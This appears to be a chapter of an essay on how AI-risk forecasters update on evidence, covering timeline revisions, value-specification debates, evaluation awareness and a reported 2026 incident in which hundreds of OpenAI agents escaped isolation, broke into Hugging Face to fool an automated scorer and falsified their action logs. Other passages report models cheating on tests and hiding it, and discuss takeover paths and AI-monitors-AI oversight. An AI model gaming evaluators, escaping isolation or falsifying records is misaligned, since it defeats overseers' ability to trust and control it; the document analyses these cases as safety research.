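Kokotajlo's forecast slipped less during 2025 than many readers thought. Several newspapers measured the delay from the scenario's date of 2027 instead of from his median at publication. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that his median had moved later by publication.

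In April 2026 the forecast dates started to get earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had previously assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo now estimated 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent time horizon of three years of work, and he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much.

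Cutting the requirement to a third removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's rate. That is a large shift to base on one person's impression of one model. The forecast already included Opus 4.6's measured time horizon, which helped shorten the doubling time, so Kokotajlo may have counted some evidence twice.

The team handled the opinions of AI company researchers more carefully. If nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, the team would have taken that as good evidence against one arriving by then. It therefore gave a little weight to the fact that some researchers did expect one, while noting that many didn't. This follows conservation of expected evidence, from the previous section.

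By August, the uplift and revenue methods gave about the same date for the Automated Coder as the time horizon method did. Kokotajlo took another month off his forecast because real events were moving about three quarters as fast as the scenario, according to the AI Futures Project. Early results from P-Zero Research also suggested that Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts at choosing experiments, at least on tasks whose results are easy to check.

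The biggest change came in November. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase. The pace due to AI alone would then be:

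1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7 times the old pace

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) compared this with the model they had published in August. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Five days after METR's report, they all thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given the milestone a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

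Lifland and colleagues reached the new date using several methods, whose results ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest came from the August model, after they discarded every simulated future that didn't match METR's figure. This procedure is doubtful because so few futures matched that the model itself may be wrong. They looked for errors in the model but came to no firm conclusion.

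### Responsiveness or noise?

Lifland's median forecast moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would have been about 6 percent, which suggests that Lifland had been updating too little. In 2021 Lifland had leaned towards late dates on the theory that people drawn to AI safety favour early ones. In 2022 Lifland admitted having "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks.

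During 2025, Lifland's median moved partly because the team kept changing its model. Each of the four moves from December 2024 to November 2025 followed a new or corrected version. A better model can expose an old mistake, but it isn't new evidence about AI progress. The moves in April and November 2026 were based more on outside measurements. Another forecaster, commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* on LessWrong, first said their own views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then conceded that those views "aren't that stable on reflection."

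The limit on movement from the previous section offers a rough test. In January 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. By the time of Lifland's AXRP interview this was 20 percent, and in November 2026 it was presumably somewhere in the authors' range of 35 to 65 percent. The squared changes add up to between 0.11 and 0.29:

Lowest: 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.11  
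Highest: 0.30² + 0.45² = 0.29

For a forecast that starts at 50 percent, the limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Kokotajlo's forecast has therefore not clearly moved too much, particularly as the limit applies to an average over many forecasts. However, after this much movement the question should be close to settled, and it is not.

The November move depends heavily on how far to trust METR's estimate. Suppose someone had given the August model an 80 percent chance of being right and a faster view 20 percent. The result had a 4 percent chance on the model and, say, 50 percent on the faster view. If the measurement is sound, the probability of the faster view rises to 76 percent. But suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the measurement is uninformative, in which case it had a 30 percent chance of coming out this high on either view:

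On the faster view: 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.42  
On the August model: 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.144  
Likelihood ratio: 0.42 ÷ 0.144 = 2.9

Now the probability of the faster view rises only to 42 percent. Similar doubts about a test hardly changed the forecast in the previous section. They matter much more here because the result was so improbable under the old model that a faulty measurement is a serious alternative explanation.

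There are good reasons to doubt the estimated acceleration. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. At 1.4, AI would have raised the pace to 1.3 times the old one, the top of the range Greenblatt expected for this year. METR also acknowledged that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

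The blogger thezvi complains instead that the news shouldn't have surprised anyone. Six weeks earlier, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. A forecaster who believed that figure should have done much of the updating then. One who distrusted a company's account of itself had reason to wait for METR, but should have been able to say so in advance. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi describes many of the November updates as late corrections, but worries that some people are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

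Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, the following week, OpenAI published richer data than METR had been able to, and found only a small increase in its own models' pace on a similar measure. If AI were already driving research at every leading company, OpenAI should have seen a larger increase. Naam also cites OpenAI's data, along with internal data from Google, as evidence that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume. Someone who had changed their forecast a lot because of METR's report should have reversed part of that change, at least until OpenAI's pretraining data, released days later, pointed towards acceleration again.

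### What Narayanan and Kapoor count as evidence

When GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged. They responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that these new supporters might not have understood the thesis, which doesn't depend on how good any one model is. They also questioned the evidence of anyone whose view of AI's future had changed because of one product update.

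That is unusually principled, but they did count GPT-5's emphasis on ease of use as evidence for their view. They saw it as a sign that AI companies were starting to accept the need for the hard work of building products and getting people to use them. If that supports their view, then a company that neglected products and still transformed the economy through raw capability should count against it.

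They rank adoption above capability because AI brings benefits and risks only when people use it, and people with access to AI don't always use it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but by their account it had only 200 million a year later. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024. Some obstacles to adoption have nothing to do with the quality of a technology. Air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the last century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious.

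This argument is weakest inside AI companies. Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. These companies can use AI in research without waiting for regulators or persuading reluctant customers. To show that AI research won't take off, Narayanan and Kapoor therefore need evidence about what AI can do.

### Can AI do open-ended research?

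In August 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of credit and six days to work (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The researchers who had written the two papers judged the agents' results and rejected both.

The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs and describes in *AI as Normal Technology* what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, then abandoned them based on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats to their existing findings. They also ignored explicit instructions, including a page limit, and finished with more than half their budget unused.

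Two papers are a tiny sample. The judges also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their well-known position could have influenced the study, and they want future teams to include people who disagree with them. A reader added that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, may come from the software that runs the agents rather than the underlying models. According to a later comment on AI as Normal Technology, another run produced many of the same failures.

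In October, a larger test, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), suggested the opposite. It measured how well AI chooses experiments and interprets their results, on eight new problems typical of AI research. The AI being tested decided what to try, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carried it out. The test compared the AI's performance with the best attempt on each problem by any of 24 human experts.

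Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as an expert (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it could reach the expert's score with less than half the computing. A run cost about a thirtieth as much. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

This weakens the claim that AI lacks the judgement to design experiments. It doesn't refute the case studies, because TasteVal gave the AI a fixed problem and a score to improve, whereas the agents in August had to decide what counted as a good answer. The acceleration also disappears when Sherburn measures final scores instead of efficiency. Final scores double steadily, about every 14.6 months.

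AI seems to be worse at judging which projects are worth doing. In August 2026, Anthropic published TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for other researchers and 50 percent for guessing.

AI's success in mathematics is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In November 2026 one of Anthropic's mathematicians used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that a proof is easy to check, and they had already predicted fast progress on such work. But finding a proof this hard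 usually means trying approaches, seeing them fail and starting again, which the agents in the case studies did badly. Perhaps those agents could have changed course with a reliable signal that they were failing. If so, better ways of checking research might remove the limitation sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

The proof also counts against their 2025 claim that there are relatively few real-world cognitive tasks on which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess. Mathematical research now looks like one of those tasks, and it matters much more than chess.

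Their remaining defence is that other bottlenecks will limit the pace of research, such as scarce computing power or the need to collect data in the real world. They appeal to Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole speeds up by:

1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If AI makes half the work a hundred times faster, the whole goes only about twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI speeds up 90 percent of the work by the same factor, the whole goes about nine times as fast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled is therefore consistent with half the work being work that AI can't yet speed up, and doesn't by itself favour *AI 2027*. A fourfold pace would be harder to explain, since AI would have to be speeding up at least three quarters of the work.

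### What would change each side's mind

The *AI 2027* team has made clear which measurements would change its dates. It would push them back if time horizons or coding uplift grew more slowly, or if events fell further behind the scenario. It has been less clear about what would make it give up the idea that automated research leads to superintelligence within a few years. This matters because a forecaster can keep postponing a date without abandoning the theory behind it. One suitable test would be whether progress speeds up much while AI does most of the research at a leading company, but the team would have to specify in advance how long the test should run.

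Narayanan and Kapoor's view is harder to test, partly by their own choice. When the *AI 2027* team asks what they expect of 2035 or 2045, they answer that dated scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview. They describe their central claim as so weak that many readers find it almost tautological, so it is hard for any observation to count against it. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale". An onlooker can still give each view a probability and revise that probability as evidence arrives, without trying to combine the views.

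Their position on self-improvement is ambiguous. In the main text of their guide, they deny that it is a crux for them. They make an exception for it only in a footnote, where they say their thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. They haven't said how much more likely, or how much of the research AI would have to do. They plan to repeat the case studies regularly, and could resolve part of the ambiguity by stating what they would conclude if the reviewers began to accept the agents' papers.

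Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other predictions are easier to test. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's recent results in forecasting tournaments cast doubt on the first prediction, though matching skilled forecasters isn't the same as clearly beating them. The title of their June 2026 essay, *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, would be wrong if a leading AI company reached the Automated Coder milestone and let its engineers go. They haven't named a speed of adoption that would refute their broader thesis, although they consider adoption most important.

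## When AI systems behave better or worse than a threat model suggests

A forecast of catastrophe depends on how AI systems behave as well as how fast they improve. Chatbots turned out to be more cooperative than some older arguments about AI risk had suggested. But in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers to cheat on a test. People disagree about how much either development should change a forecast.

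### Did GPT-4 solve a problem that MIRI called hard?

For years, writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warned that a machine might do what people asked for instead of what they wanted. In a parable by Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a genie to get their mother far away from a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares gave the example of the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

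In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 should make MIRI more optimistic:

1. MIRI had said it would be hard to specify human values, meaning to produce an explicit function that rates any outcome about as well as a person would.
2. GPT-4 comes close to being such a function. It judges most outcomes about as sensibly as an average person, and it usually does what users mean.
3. One of the problems that MIRI called hard is therefore mostly solved, so alignment is easier than MIRI thought.

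Barnett distinguished specifying values from understanding them. An AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or stay silent, in which case nobody could use what it knew. GPT-4 gives its judgements in plain words, which a programmer can feed into another system. Barnett didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

MIRI answered that making an AI care about what people want had always been the hard part. Rob Bensinger had already written an essay about a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that any superintelligence would be good at predicting what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and good predictions don't do that. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would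 be useful if the machine could work at all.

The older texts give each side some support. Soares warns in the abstract of his paper on value learning that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them, and MIRI's 2017 research agenda makes the same point. But he also warns in the paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task." In the 2017 talk, Soares said it was critical both to design a process that learns the right values and to connect it properly to the part of the system that acts. Bensinger's genie is also ambiguous. Barnett reads it as a machine that pursues a badly written goal too faithfully, in which case writing the goal is part of the problem.

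MIRI's writers presented specifying values as a serious difficulty, and that difficulty now looks smaller. They never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people, and Barnett never said they did. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that neither of them had expected AI to get this good at language before it could match humans at science, and called this an update to some of their models.

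The size of the update depends on how much of the problem remains. Soares puts choosing the right goal at less than a fifth of it. Suppose someone had given a 50 percent chance that people would manage to specify human values and a 10 percent chance that they could then make an AI care about them. If GPT-4 raises the first figure to 95 percent, the chance of success changes as follows:

Before: 0.50 × 0.10 = 5 percent  
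After: 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5 percent

The chance of success has nearly doubled, from 5 to 9.5 percent, but the chance of failure has fallen only from 95 to 90.5 percent. Barnett can therefore call the update large and Soares can call it small even if they agree on the numbers.

Soares also doubted that GPT-4 supplies the right kind of function. Knowing what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is different from naming a goal that a vastly more powerful system could pursue to the limit with good results. Soares thinks careful people could name such a goal only indirectly, for example by telling the AI to work out what they would want after long reflection. When Barnett asked for a testable prediction, Soares suggested that a model trained only on pre-1990 text wouldn't think of such an indirect scheme, but noted that this tests the relevant ability only loosely.

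Another participant pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including bad ones. Training produces a good goal only if that goal is easier to find than the alternatives, and GPT-4's fluency about ethics is weak evidence that it is. MIRI's critics fairly asked in return how anyone knows that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Neither side could measure a model's motives, so this part of the dispute depended on starting assumptions.

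### Who gets credit for good behaviour?

In one exchange, a pessimist said they expected AI to look "pretty great until it explodes." A critic replied that a theory that allows almost anything before the explosion spreads its probability over many outcomes. The critic argued that their own account of how training works had predicted helpful models, so the models' good behaviour should count in its favour. The pessimist answered that both views made the same short-term predictions and so deserved equal credit.

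Both were applying Bayes' rule correctly, but they disagreed about what pessimists had predicted. If one view gives good behaviour a 90 percent chance and a vaguer one gives it 50 percent, observing good behaviour raises the odds of the first view relative to the second by a factor of 1.8. The odds don't change if both views give it 90 percent.

The critic gave examples of pessimistic ideas that seemed to predict trouble. If human values are fragile and laborious to specify, it should have been hard to make GPT-4 helpful. Constitutional AI has a model judge possible training examples against written principles. If an AI that reasons about itself runs into deep philosophical puzzles, this method should have gone badly, but it worked well.

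"Pessimism" covers several views, and the evidence affects them differently. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 divides their belief among four views, then sees chatbots that usually do what people mean. The numbers are invented.

| View | Before | Chance of well-behaved chatbots | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present alignment methods keep working | 50% | 90% | 59% |
| They fail once AI is far beyond humans | 15% | 90% | 18% |
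| They fail once AI works alone for long periods | 15% | 90% | 18% |
| Human values are too hard to specify | 20% | 20% | 5% |

The three pessimistic views together drop from 50 to 41 percent, so optimism rises from 50 to 59 percent. All of that gain comes from the last view, which has little probability left to lose. Even if further good behaviour ruled that view out completely, optimism would only reach 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5 percent, and more good behaviour after that wouldn't change the forecast.

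A pessimist who moves from the fourth view to the second after seeing GPT-4 can't claim to have expected its behavior. That's why the argument over MIRI's old texts was worth having, though parts of it were tedious.

Someone else objected to the whole scoring exercise, comparing it to judging a theory of Go by its predictions about chess. It is reasonable not to fault a theory for being vague about chatbots if it concerns only the world after AGI. But then events before AGI can't support the theory either, so it has to rest on its arguments alone.

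Barnett found a better way to use early evidence by asking when alignment methods will fail. GPT-4's developers relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. People can use aligned AI to help align the next model only if this method works until AI is somewhat beyond human level. Each level of capability that AI reaches without a failure should therefore be somewhat reassuring.

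Suppose a pessimist thinks the methods will fail at one of ten successive levels, each equally likely, and an onlooker gives that view a 50 percent chance of being right. After four levels without failure:

Chance that the pessimist is right: 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5 percent  
Chance of failure at the next level: 0.375 ÷ 6 = 6.25 percent

At the start, the chance of failure at the first level was only 5 percent. The onlooker should now be less worried overall but slightly more worried about the next model. The results from the first four levels are not evidence against a pessimist who expects failure only at superintelligence, so Barnett asked for something more specific.

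One person said in 2023 that events had gone basically as they expected. They predicted that human feedback would fail in systems that act independently, know a lot about their own situation and have reasoning that people can't read. GPT-4 hardly acted independently, so it didn't meet the first condition. The same person also predicted that the failure wouldn't look like a genie taking a wish too literally, because a capable system wouldn't be that stupid.

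### Researchers who became less worried

By early 2026, some people who had worked on AI safety for years had become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Alignment with Awakening* later put the figure at 5 percent. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current strategies would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research.

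At the midpoints of Dalrymple's ranges, the odds of extinction fell from 0.82 to 0.07. To justify that drop, the evidence must have been about 12 times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. Good behaviour alone can be such strong evidence only for someone who had expected dangerous AI to reveal itself early. If good behaviour rules out every pessimistic view except those that predicted it, it multiplies the odds of catastrophe by s, the surviving views' share of the probability originally given to pessimistic views. A 12-fold drop requires an s of about 8 percent, compared with 60 percent in the invented example above.

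According to Transformer, Dalrymple is also optimistic about using weaker but trusted AI to monitor stronger AI, particularly because current models are more aligned than he expected. If such monitoring works, it reduces the risk even on some of the surviving views.

Garriga-Alonso's case rests on four arguments besides the models' good behavior. Models learn from human text what people consider good, so later training only has to bring it out. Progress has been smooth enough that no single new model can seize power, so developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. The models' written reasoning has never shown a plan to take over, and they aren't yet clever enough to hide one. Each aligned model can also help supervise the next, which is only slightly more capable.

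Readers objected that models do misbehave. One noted that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on 35 percent of impossible programming tasks even when told to report that a task was impossible. In response to such evidence, Garriga-Alonso said that cheating was much rarer than he would have expected from reinforcement learning, and that new releases seemed to reduce it.

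Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that current models are quite well aligned, but disputed the plan of having each model supervise the next. He argued that a misaligned model helping to build its successor could sabotage the safety research and pass on its own goals without seizing power itself. He also argued that capabilities grow exponentially, so the gap between successive models keeps widening. Another researcher answered that whether the gap widens depends on the units, and that successive models have stayed about equally far apart on scales based on how often one model outperforms another. Hubinger accepted that the measurement is tricky but still found the growth in METR's time horizons and in AI revenue suggestive. He gives each of his scenarios less than a 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe.

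Jan Leike, also of Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said that basic methods of overseeing AI had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break down once models are far more capable than humans. Most of the risks that worry these three are in the second row of the table, and the good behaviour of today's models can't reduce them.

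### What a test is worth if the model recognises it

Much of the evidence for good behaviour comes from tests, and a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls the lack of very significant scheming (models hiding their real goals from their developers) or collusion perhaps the best news in AI safety, because it lets people use models to monitor other models. But the essay warns that models already have a lot of situational awareness, and that if they started scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard.

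An evaluator can easily calculate the discount. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned. An aligned model would pass the test 95 percent of the time. A misaligned model would pass 30 percent of the time if it believed the situation was real, but 95 percent of the time if it recognised the test.

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Its chance of passing | Chance it is misaligned after a pass | After a failure |
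|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 7% | 78% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 14% | 65% |
| 90% | 88.5% | 19% | 37% |

In the last row, a pass lowers the estimate by only one point. Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. Failures are also weaker evidence here, though they remain more informative than passes.

Failures can also mislead because a model may treat an obviously staged scenario as a hint about what its users want. Garriga-Alonso argues this about a well-known experiment in which an AI trader acts on inside information and then lies about it. The set-up practically encourages the trade, and the model stopped when the instructions made clear that insider trading was forbidden. Someone who discounts passed tests because the model may be putting on an act should be equally willing to discount failures for this reason, in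 line with conservation of expected evidence.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost information by reading the model's reasoning. METR (2025) did this with models that had cheated on its tests and found that they were aware the cheating went against users' intentions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a case at Anthropic in which researchers used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool showed Claude Mythos working out how to hide what it had done after it came across the answer key to a test. These methods are reliable only to the extent that the words match whatever drives the behaviour.

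Behavior in ordinary use is another check, because the model is less likely to identify the situation as a test. But an assistant answering emails rarely has the opportunity to do serious harm, so its good conduct there is also weak evidence.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident happened during a test, and the agents knew it. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure how well they could exploit known software flaws. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way.

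About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt are outside researchers whom OpenAI invited to investigate.

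The agents had already found a general way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Most joined the attack to learn enough about the scorer to fool it. The first reports had assumed that they wanted the answer key, as had Ajeya Cotra before investigating. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent quickly joined.

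Some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for other agents. Others worked on falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries. The false entries they found were small, obvious trials. In a post about the report, Greenblatt (2026) explains that the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer, and that a search for attempts to deceive people found little.

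Safety researchers call this pattern score-seeking, meaning that the AI pursues a high score on its current task regardless of instructions or side effects. It differs from scheming, in which the AI hides its goals throughout development so that it can pursue them later. Soon after the incident became public, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh told Fortune (2026) that it showed no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users. The investigation a month later mostly supports this, but the agents did put a lot of effort into misleading an evaluator. That evaluator was a program partly by luck, and a human reviewer would have relied on the same records.

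There are good reasons to be cautious about the findings on motive. OpenAI dictated the terms of the investigation and limited its scope to one week of an episode that lasted about two months, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators had six days on site and far more data than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied to them, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

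Wijk and colleagues noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. They think this may have made the agents' motives look better, and their coordination more impressive, than they were. The first error would make the incident seem less alarming and the second would make it seem more alarming, so it isn't clear which way a reader should correct.

### How each side read it

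Many pessimists saw the incident as confirmation of what they had been saying for years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls it "exactly what has been predicted," on several levels. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the fullest argument for this in Astral Codex Ten. Early language models mostly imitated people, which made the old story of a machine that pursues its goal too literally look outdated. *AI 2027* had argued that this was temporary. It predicted that once companies trained models to complete long tasks, the models would acquire goals based on success at those tasks and pursue them in ways nobody intended.

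Alexander also lists facts that make the incident less alarming. A hacking test naturally suggests hacking to the AI taking it, some safeguards were off, OpenAI may have set up the test environment badly, and AI had been cheating on tests for years. The Decoder notes that METR had recently documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

Cotra, who had expected something much smaller, wrote that compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." When readers asked how a takeover could be so close, Cotra replied that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. A takeover could then develop in stages as newer models joined in and the company handed over more of its work. People can check the six-month forecast in early 2027, although a hidden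 operation may be hard to find.

Some people changed their minds a lot. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone at an organisation focused on AI safety who had put the probability of doom at 5 to 15 percent and now considers a serious loss of control the default outcome unless society responds. The writer admits that the old estimate was mostly a matter of mood, so part of the change corrects a number the writer had never fully believed. The same is true of the people in Carlsmith's essay who were shaken by models they had expected. The blogger Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports a rise from 3.38 to 17.42 percent in about a year, a sixfold increase in the odds.

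Those less alarmed had several arguments. One, from Haldar's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, is that the incident was more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Haldar would prefer an account written like an air-accident report rather than one about agents sacrificing themselves. Better isolation might well have prevented the break-in by limiting what the agents could do, but the dispute about alignment is over how they acted without that limit.

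The economist Tyler Cowen was somewhat reassured that the first such incident did little harm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander replies that the first symptom of cancer may be a mild cough. Cowen is right that a mild first incident is evidence against rogue AI eventually doing great harm, but Alexander is right that the evidence is weak. If a first incident had a 95 percent chance of being mild in a world where rogue AI never does great harm, and an 80 percent chance in a world where it eventually does, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2.

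Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, raised the most important objection. He suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models any alignment training, in which case their behaviour can't show that such training fails. But he wasn't sure the training would have prevented the attack, since released models often cheat too.

The later investigation didn't settle this. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI redacted some details of its training. The other 5 percent were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, so the objection is much weaker for them. But the investigators looked only at agents that had used the message board, so their figures can't be used to estimate how often Sol behaves this way.

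The four views from earlier show how much depends on Shlegeris's question. Suppose an incident like this had a 15 percent chance of happening by now under the first two views and a 60 percent chance under the others. The last column allows for a 50 percent chance that the models had no proper alignment training, which would make the chance of the incident 40 percent under every view.

| View | Before the incident | After | After, allowing for doubt about training |
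|---|---|---|---|
| Present alignment methods keep working | 59% | 35% | 50% |
| They fail once AI is far beyond humans | 18% | 11% | 15% |
| They fail once AI works alone for long periods | 18% | 42% | 27% |
| Human values are too hard to specify | 5% | 12% | 8% |

The doubt is worth 15 points to the optimist, so OpenAI could narrow the disagreement simply by describing how it trained the model.

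The second row fails along with the first. Someone who expected AI to look great until it was far beyond humans didn't predict hundreds of agents attacking a company in 2026, and shouldn't take credit for it. The credit belongs to forecasts of trouble from independent agents in particular, including *AI 2027* and a 2023 prediction of where human feedback would fail. That prediction was right on two of its three conditions, that the agents would act independently and that they would think hard about their situation. It was wrong on the third, because people could still read the agents' reasoning.

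Evidence from after the July incident will be harder to interpret. If OpenAI trains its models against every kind of cheating it catches, they may stop cheating, or they may learn to cheat in ways that nobody catches. Visible incidents would become rarer in both cases, so a quiet year would barely help distinguish them (its likelihood ratio would be close to 1). Beth Barnes of METR therefore credited OpenAI with resisting the temptation to train on the models' written reasoning. Punishing models for bad thoughts may teach them to stop writing those thoughts down, and investigators could not have established the agents' motives in July without that written record.

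## Score forecasts that have come due

Once a question has resolved, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into one number. Forecasters mostly use the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score, used in earlier sections, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions, so lower is better. The logarithmic score is ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero if the forecaster was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher is better.

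Both rules reward honesty. The section on expert judgement showed this for the Brier score and a belief of 70 percent. For any belief q, someone who reports p should expect a Brier score of:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression in p is 2(p − q), so the score improves as p approaches q from either side and is best at p = q. The expected logarithmic score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also best there. Some sensible-looking rules reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed an event was 70 percent likely would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. That falls as p rises, so they would do best by claiming to be certain.

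The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most over confident mistakes. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1 percent and another gave it 0.1 percent, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9. The logarithmic score also fits Bayes' rule, because over unrelated questions the difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio for the whole set of outcomes.

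A forecaster needs more than good calibration to score well. Suppose half of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 50 percent every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 80 percent for 50 of the events, of which 40 happen, and 20 percent for the rest, of which 10 happen. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score, 0.16, because they can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

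A score also has to be compared with a baseline, the score a simple method would have got on the same questions. If only 5 percent of events happen, someone who always says 5 percent gets a Brier score of 0.0475 without knowing anything else about them. A score of 0.05 would therefore be unimpressive on those questions but excellent on questions where half the events happen.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

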